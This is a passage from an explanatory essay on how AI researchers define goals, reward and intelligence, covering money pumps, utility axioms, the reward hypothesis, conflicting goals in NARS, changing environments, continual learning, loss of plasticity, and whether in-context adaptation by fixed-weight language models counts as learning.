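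The agent could protect itself by never taking back anything it has given up. It would then stop at A, having paid $2, but only by refusing a trade that it prefers. It might also never meet such a trader. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, rejects the argument that advanced AI systems will have to act like expected utility maximizers to avoid exploitation. Bales suggests that it is sometimes more useful to ask what goals, if any, such a system is likely to develop than to model its decisions formally.

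### When one utility is enough

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions under which a single utility function can represent an agent's preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain these conditions using choices between snacks, including gambles such as a coin toss between an apple and a banana.

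- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, also likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a gamble between an apple and chocolate to the same gamble with a banana in place of the apple.
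- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if its preferences match a ranking of the options by the expected value of some utility function. To find this function, we can set the utility of the apple at 1 and the chocolate at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

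The agent in the money pump breaks transitivity. The other conditions are easier to question. Someone may be unable to choose between justice and mercy without being indifferent between them, which breaks completeness. If they were indifferent, a slightly more merciful option would settle the choice, but it doesn't. Someone who thinks a chance of a better snack is never worth even a tiny risk of death breaks continuity.

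### Can reward express every goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward. McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if both are right, fully solving reinforcement learning, the problem of learning to maximize reward, would be enough to build AI.

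David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals or machines. They wanted agents to keep a separate score for each objective, and thought maximizing one number carried an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

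Part of this dispute is mathematical. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a designer can get a learning agent to do by choosing its rewards. The rewards must be "Markov", meaning that they depend only on what has just happened. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. Abel and colleagues prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

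For example, suppose Bob walks through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and Alice wants him to use the same side both times. If he goes left in the first room, the left door in the second must earn him more reward than the right one, but if he goes right, the right door must earn him more. No reward for the second door can do both unless it depends on which door he used in the first room.

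Two separate scores solve the problem. One gives +1 for going right in the first room and −1 for going right in the second. The other reverses the signs. Both give 0 for going left.

| Bob's route | One score | Other score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right, left | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If Alice requires at least 0 on both scores, she accepts exactly the routes she wants, but if she adds the scores, all four routes tie. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of scores picks out that set.

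A single number would also be enough if Bob remembered the first door and the reward could depend on his memory. The example therefore counts against rewards without memory but not against rewards with only one number, so it supports Vamplew and colleagues less than it first appears to. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal's representation from its meaning. Here the instruction in English, the two scores and the single reward with memory are three forms with the same meaning.

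Bowling and colleagues also object to treating a task as a set of policies. If the goal is only to follow a certain policy, an agent achieves it by carrying out that policy, which takes little intelligence. They instead define a goal as a preference between possible histories, whatever environment the agent is in. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a single reward can always express them, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

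For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that the preferences must meet exactly one more condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same experience *t* to the beginning of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The utility of the longer history is then

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

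where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the added experience. If *r*(*t*) is 2, γ(*t*) is 0.9 and the rest of the history is worth 10, the whole history is worth 11.

Someone who would rather go to bed than work late, but has the opposite preference after a cup of coffee, violates this condition. The coffee reverses the preference, but multiplying a difference by a positive number or zero can't reverse its sign. A Markov reward could express the preference only if the later experiences included some trace of the coffee, such as how awake the person feels.

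The theorem doesn't settle whether the reward hypothesis is true, because people can still disagree about whether real goals meet the five conditions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to rule out goals that an agent can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. That seems right for circular preferences, which few people would defend once they noticed them. It is much less obvious for justice and mercy, since someone who can't compare the two may be seeing the problem accurately rather than making a mistake in reasoning.

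Silver and colleagues made a claim about what produces intelligence, so none of these results refutes them. Evolution or a training program might produce an intelligent agent by rewarding it, even if the agent ended up with goals that no reward could express.

### How NARS handles conflicting goals

Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, argue that a general-purpose system usually can't evaluate every action by a single value function. Its goals conflict and change, it has too little time to check each action against all of them, and some goals have no natural common unit such as money. Hammer (2022), who compared NARS with Q-learning, notes that reinforcement learning usually treats the goal as fixed. NARS itself estimates how desirable something is and keeps revising that estimate.

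NARS treats desires as a kind of belief. It uses D to stand for a state in which all its goals are satisfied, without specifying what D contains. The desire-value of a statement S is the degree to which the evidence supports "if S, then D". Like any other belief in NARS, it has two parts, frequency and confidence. The frequency is the share of S's consequences that are good for the system's goals, and the confidence depends on how many consequences the system has considered.

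Suppose NARS is the office assistant and S is "ignore all messages until noon". NARS evaluates 10 consequences of S related to the report and finds that 9 are good, but of 10 others related to the messages, it finds that only 2 are good.

| Goals considered | Good consequences | All consequences | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Messages | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
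| Both | 11 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

NARS adopts S as a goal only if S's desire-value is high enough. If it has to decide after considering only the report, it will probably ignore the messages, but with a little more time it may not. The delay between desiring something and pursuing it is deliberate. Without it, the system might act on one goal and then find that it had ruined a more important one.

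The table still puts the report and the messages on one scale, although Wang and Hammer present this approach as an alternative to a single value function. A good consequence for one cancels a bad consequence for the other, and a goal with more known consequences has more influence. NARS therefore compares goals that supposedly have no common unit, but it does so case by case, so a designer doesn't have to set their relative weights in advance.

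A system that judges by whichever goals it happens to consider can also fall into a money pump. Someone looking for a flat might prefer A to B when thinking about rent, B to C when thinking about the journey to work, and C to A when thinking about sunlight. If NARS considered all three goals for each flat, each flat would have a single frequency, and preferences based on those frequencies couldn't form a circle. But under time pressure, NARS may have to choose before it has considered all three.

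### By whose standard?

We can partly score an agent with conflicting goals even if nobody has decided how much each goal matters. Suppose one assistant finishes a report and answers six messages, while another finishes the report and answers four. The first did better by any standard that values both goals. But if a third assistant answers all ten messages and misses the report's deadline, we can't compare it with the first unless somebody decides whether the report is worth more than four messages. Goertzel's formula has weights for goals, but somebody has to choose them. If the assistant works for a company, the company's weights seem right. It is less clear whose weights to use for an animal or a person, since neither exists to serve anyone else's goals.

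When an agent's preferences are inconsistent, there is no way to say how well it did overall by its own standard, because whichever of A, B and C it holds, it prefers one of the others. But if it prefers more money to less, the full circle of trades still leaves it worse off by that standard, because it ends with the same C as before and $3 less.

Even this verdict depends on treating the C the agent started with and the C it ended with as the same outcome. An observer could say the agent enjoys trading and was happy to pay $3 for three trades. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, we can make any behaviour look consistent, much as an observer of Newell's agents can always find some knowledge and goals that make their actions rational. So before the agent acts, a tester has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

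When an agent's goals change, its success also depends on which goals we count. Someone who sets out to become a doctor and ends up a contented musician failed by the original goal but succeeded by the later one. If we always used the latest goals, an agent could get a perfect score by wanting whatever had just happened, which is like giving itself the maximum reward. If we always used the original goals, we would mark down someone for abandoning a goal they had learned was bad. A reasonable compromise is to judge each action by the agent's goals at the time, and a change of goals by the agent's reasons for it. But judging those reasons requires a standard for good reasons, which a measure of success doesn't provide.

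## What each definition requires when the environment changes

An agent whose goal stays the same may still have to change its behaviour when its environment changes. An ice-cream seller's trade rises every summer and falls every winter, and after a year or two the seller can plan for this because the seasons follow a fixed law that the seller can learn. The seller can't plan in the same way for the week when a film makes everybody want frozen yogurt, because fashion either follows no such law or follows one that involves too many people for any seller to learn.

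Researchers call an environment stationary if the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation, not on the date. Whether an environment counts as changing therefore depends partly on how we describe the situation. If the seller's description includes the month, the seasonal trade counts as stationary.

### Can an action change the environment?

Wang objects that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, as Legg and Hutter assume, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. That doesn't follow, because in their framework each percept can depend on the history, which includes the agent's own actions. Suppose we add an action to the coin game that bends both coins so that each lands heads 90% of the time. For the rest of the game, two heads come up in 81% of rounds instead of 25%, so the action changes how the coins land as well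 as the player's rewards.

The player can't change the function μ, which specifies from the start what would happen if somebody bent the coins. Keeping μ fixed is a weak restriction, since a fixed function can describe a world in which many things change.

Part of Wang's objection still holds. Legg and Hutter defend their assumption by noting that standard physics contains no uncomputable laws. Wang replies that a description of the world in physics isn't the world itself, and that their position leaves no need for generalization and abstraction. The practical side of this reply is stronger. Even if physics determined how every hotel guest will behave, a receptionist couldn't use it to predict who will complain tonight. The receptionist needs rough rules about guests, and these can fail.

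A limited agent may also be unable to consider the true law at all. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) explains that an agent is part of the world it models, so a complete model would have to contain a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Even AIXI has a version of this problem, because it considers only computable worlds and a world containing AIXI isn't computable.

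Xu calls an environment open partly because an agent spends its life in a limited area, and the regularities it has relied on there may not hold elsewhere. This can happen even if the world follows a fixed law. For example, a driver who has only driven in France will have to relearn some habits in England, though neither country has changed its rules.

### Long and short memories

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one gives an average reward of 0.8 for the first 1,000 trials and 0.2 after that. The agent chooses whichever option it currently estimates to be better.

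One agent, the Averager, estimates the risky option by the mean of all its past payoffs. Another, the Tracker, moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. If we treat every payoff as equal to its average, their estimates *n* trials after the change are

Averager: (800 + 0.2*n*)/(1,000 + *n*)

Tracker: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9^*n*

The Averager's estimate takes 1,000 trials to fall to 0.5. Each of those trials yields 0.3 less than the safe option, so the Averager loses about 300. The Tracker's estimate falls below 0.5 after 7 trials, so the Tracker loses about 2.

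When nothing changes, the Averager does better, because real payoffs vary by chance and its estimate moves less in response. Suppose the risky option pays 1 in 80% of trials and 0 in the rest. After 1,000 trials, five 0s in a row would lower the Averager's estimate from 0.8 to 0.796 but the Tracker's from 0.8 to 0.47, and the Tracker would switch to the safe option. The chance of at least one such run in 1,000 trials is more than one in five. Unless the Tracker sometimes tries the risky option again, it will stay with the safe one and earn 0.3 less per trial on average.

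The Tracker's "tenth" is in effect a built-in guess about how fast the world changes. An agent that can test such guesses doesn't have to commit to one. Suppose a Bayesian agent initially considers it 1,024 times as likely that the payoffs never change as that they drop after trial 1,000. After that trial, each 0 is four times as likely if the payoffs have dropped as if they haven't, and each 1 is a quarter as likely. The odds become even once the agent has seen five more 0s than 1s since trial 1,000, which takes about eight trials on average if the payoffs did drop. The agent reacts almost as fast as the Tracker, but only because its hypotheses already included the right kind of change. AIXI works the same way, and its hypotheses include every computable pattern of change.

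Universal intelligence would score all three by their rewards, giving simpler worlds more weight. If it takes 10 extra bits to describe the drop, the Averager's loss of 300 there counts no more than a loss of 0.3 in the unchanging world, though worlds that change in other ways would add to the total. Bounded optimality favours whichever program does best across the designer's mix of worlds. Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, so by his definition the Averager is adapting even while it loses.

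### How fast is too fast?

Wang prefers a fixed ability to intelligence in a world that changes little, and says that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is therefore worth having only when the world changes at a moderate rate.

We can test this by letting the risky option's payoff alternate between exactly 0.8 and exactly 0.2. Suppose the agent always sees this payoff, even when it chooses the other option, so it doesn't need to explore. The table gives the average payoff per trial.

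| Trials between changes | Always safe | Tracker | Agent that knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The Tracker's results fit Wang's view. It does well when changes are rare, but when they come on every trial it is always one step behind and would do better not to adapt at all. The last column suggests that speed isn't the obstacle, since strict alternation is fast but very easy to predict. Adaptation fails when the past contains no clue to what comes next, or when the agent can't find it.

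Wang's point that a fixed ability is best in a static world holds only if a designer, or evolution, has already found the right ability. A newcomer who doesn't know which of two options is better still has something to learn, even if neither option ever changes.

### Agents that never stop learning

Learning can end in a static world once the agent has found the best policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines, in four steps, the problems where learning can't end.

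1. Choose a set of ways to behave, which they call a basis. In the example, it could be "always safe" and "always risky".
2. Describe the agent as switching between members of the basis as its history grows. They prove that every agent fits such a description for some basis.
3. Ask whether the agent could ever settle on one member for good. If it never does, it is a continual learner.
4. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learners.

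The original example isn't continual by this definition, because the best agent always chooses the safe option after trial 1,000. It would be continual if the risky option never stopped changing.

In Abel and colleagues' experiment, an agent moved around a grid with ten possible arrangements of walls and rewards. At each step, the arrangement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, and the agent wasn't told which one was in force. They compared two versions of Q-learning. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way toward each new target, like the Tracker, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the first earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

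The same agent can count as a continual learner or not, depending on the basis. If we add the Tracker's rule to the basis, an agent that follows that rule forever has settled on one member of the basis and no longer counts as learning, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning needs a reference point like this, and that practical limits usually suggest one. For a neural network, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of its weights. That is good enough for engineering, but because the answer still depends on the basis, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is still learning.

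*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) applies the definition to deployed systems. Developers commonly train a system, fix its policy and retrain it from time to time. This approach treats deployment as a series of separate problems, each with a final answer. The paper argues instead for agents that decide when and how to update.

The definition is useful in Wang's dispute with Legg and Hutter because it is based only on success but still implies Wang's requirement that an agent keep adapting, though only for problems where stopping would make the agent less successful.

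### A fixed world too big to learn

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that such problems are normal. Their "big world hypothesis", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), such an agent can't represent the best policy, so more data won't enable it to learn that policy.

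An agent with limited resources may need to keep learning even in a world that never changes. Suppose a courier works in a different one of a city's ten districts each month and has a notebook with room for only one district's one-way streets. The streets stay the same, but a notebook filled once will be right for only one month in ten, while one rewritten every month will be right most of the time. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the ultimate reason to keep learning is that an agent's approximation should suit the part of the world it is in now. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that a small agent must also choose what to discard. They complain that researchers test this in artificial worlds that change in unnatural ways.

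A courier with a big enough notebook could stop rewriting it, so the argument depends on the agent staying much smaller than its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* tries to remove this dependence by making each agent part of its environment and always smaller than it. It concludes that any such agent does worse if it stops learning. But the agent's goal in that proof is "interactivity", which means behaving in increasingly complex ways that remain predictable from its own experience. That goal itself requires the agent to keep changing, so the result doesn't show that a thermostat, or a courier who never leaves one district, would gain anything from continuing to learn.

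*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that AI models converge on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one without further training. Both hypotheses could be partly true. For example, a model might need to learn only once how cities work but still have to find out each day which roads are closed.

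### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that should keep learning may be unable to. A neural network trained on something new tends to forget what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can also get worse at learning anything new, a separate problem called loss of plasticity.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that neural networks can get worse at learning as they train on more tasks. Each task was to tell apart pictures from two of 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Later tasks were no harder, so a fall in accuracy meant that the networks were learning less well. They got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs.

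Another experiment used a simulated robot ant that learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. When the researchers kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but after 20 million it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become inactive. So long training caused the damage even when the environment stayed the same.

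Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. It kept networks learning in all these experiments, though the ant experiment also used a penalty on large weights.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They repeatedly trained each model on a cycle of eight languages, and after each cycle measured how efficiently a copy learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models got worse at learning it from the first cycle on, while a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The largest improved at first but eventually got worse too. Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, though not in proportion to their size. These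 models are tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from this experiment whether today's largest models lose this ability in practice.

These results matter for Chollet's definition because a system's efficiency at acquiring skills can fall as it acquires them, so one score may not describe it for long. They also show a gap in Wang's definition, because a network that has lost its plasticity still adjusts to every new example, which looks like an attempt to adapt. Xu's definition classifies the ant more sensibly, because the ant fails its condition that performance should tend to improve while the environment is stable.

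### Is a model learning if its weights never change?

Most deployed language models avoid both problems by keeping their weights fixed. In 2025 people in the field disagreed about how much this matters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

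Some systems do update their weights in use. Javed's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose models learn from large batches of data from many users. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, as 25 product configurations came into production. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods.

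Much of the work in 2026 gives the model a memory instead of changing its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require changes to the weights, but that a longer context window isn't enough, because its contents are lost when the session ends and models attend less well to long contexts. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) stored verdicts and corrections from its work in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as a version that only looked things up in a fixed store, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a problem with memory, in which a rule that a coding agent learns from one kind of bug can turn up in its instructions for another. In November, *Where Should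 LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) was still comparing changes to the context with changes to the weights, and recommended studying them together.

Sutton doesn't accept that adapting in context is learning. "Their weights never change," he says of language models. Javed explains that new context changes a model's state, and the model has already learned how to respond to different states. Most of the definitions don't distinguish between adapting in context and learning.

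| Definition | Does adapting in context count? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge level | Yes, as using knowledge | The model overlooks something in a long context |
| Universal intelligence | Yes, because a policy may depend on the whole history | Reward depends on something the model no longer has in its context |
| Bounded optimality | Yes, if no other program does better on the machine | A program that updates its weights might do better |
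| Resource rationality | Yes, if it is worth the cost | Rereading the same notes for every task may cost more than training on them once |
| Insufficient knowledge and resources | Probably | The model can't revise what is in its weights |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, if the model reaches the required skill | The task needs more experience than the context can hold |

Chollet's definition is the clearest case, because ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability. The model, with its weights fixed, is the learning system, and what it has inferred about a game is the skill program.

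Wang can't easily exclude a language model with fixed weights and a growing memory, because his own system, NARS, has much the same structure, with fixed rules and changing beliefs. Javed's argument is also too broad, since every learner has some part that stays fixed. Even a network that updates its weights does so by a rule that somebody fixed in advance.

NARS can revise any belief it has about the world, whereas a note in a model's context can only override what training put into the weights. If someone deletes the note, the old belief returns. As an example of a deeper change, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. To test whether notes could allow this kind of relearning, someone would have to give a model with fixed weights a memory and a similar loss,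 then let it practise for that long.
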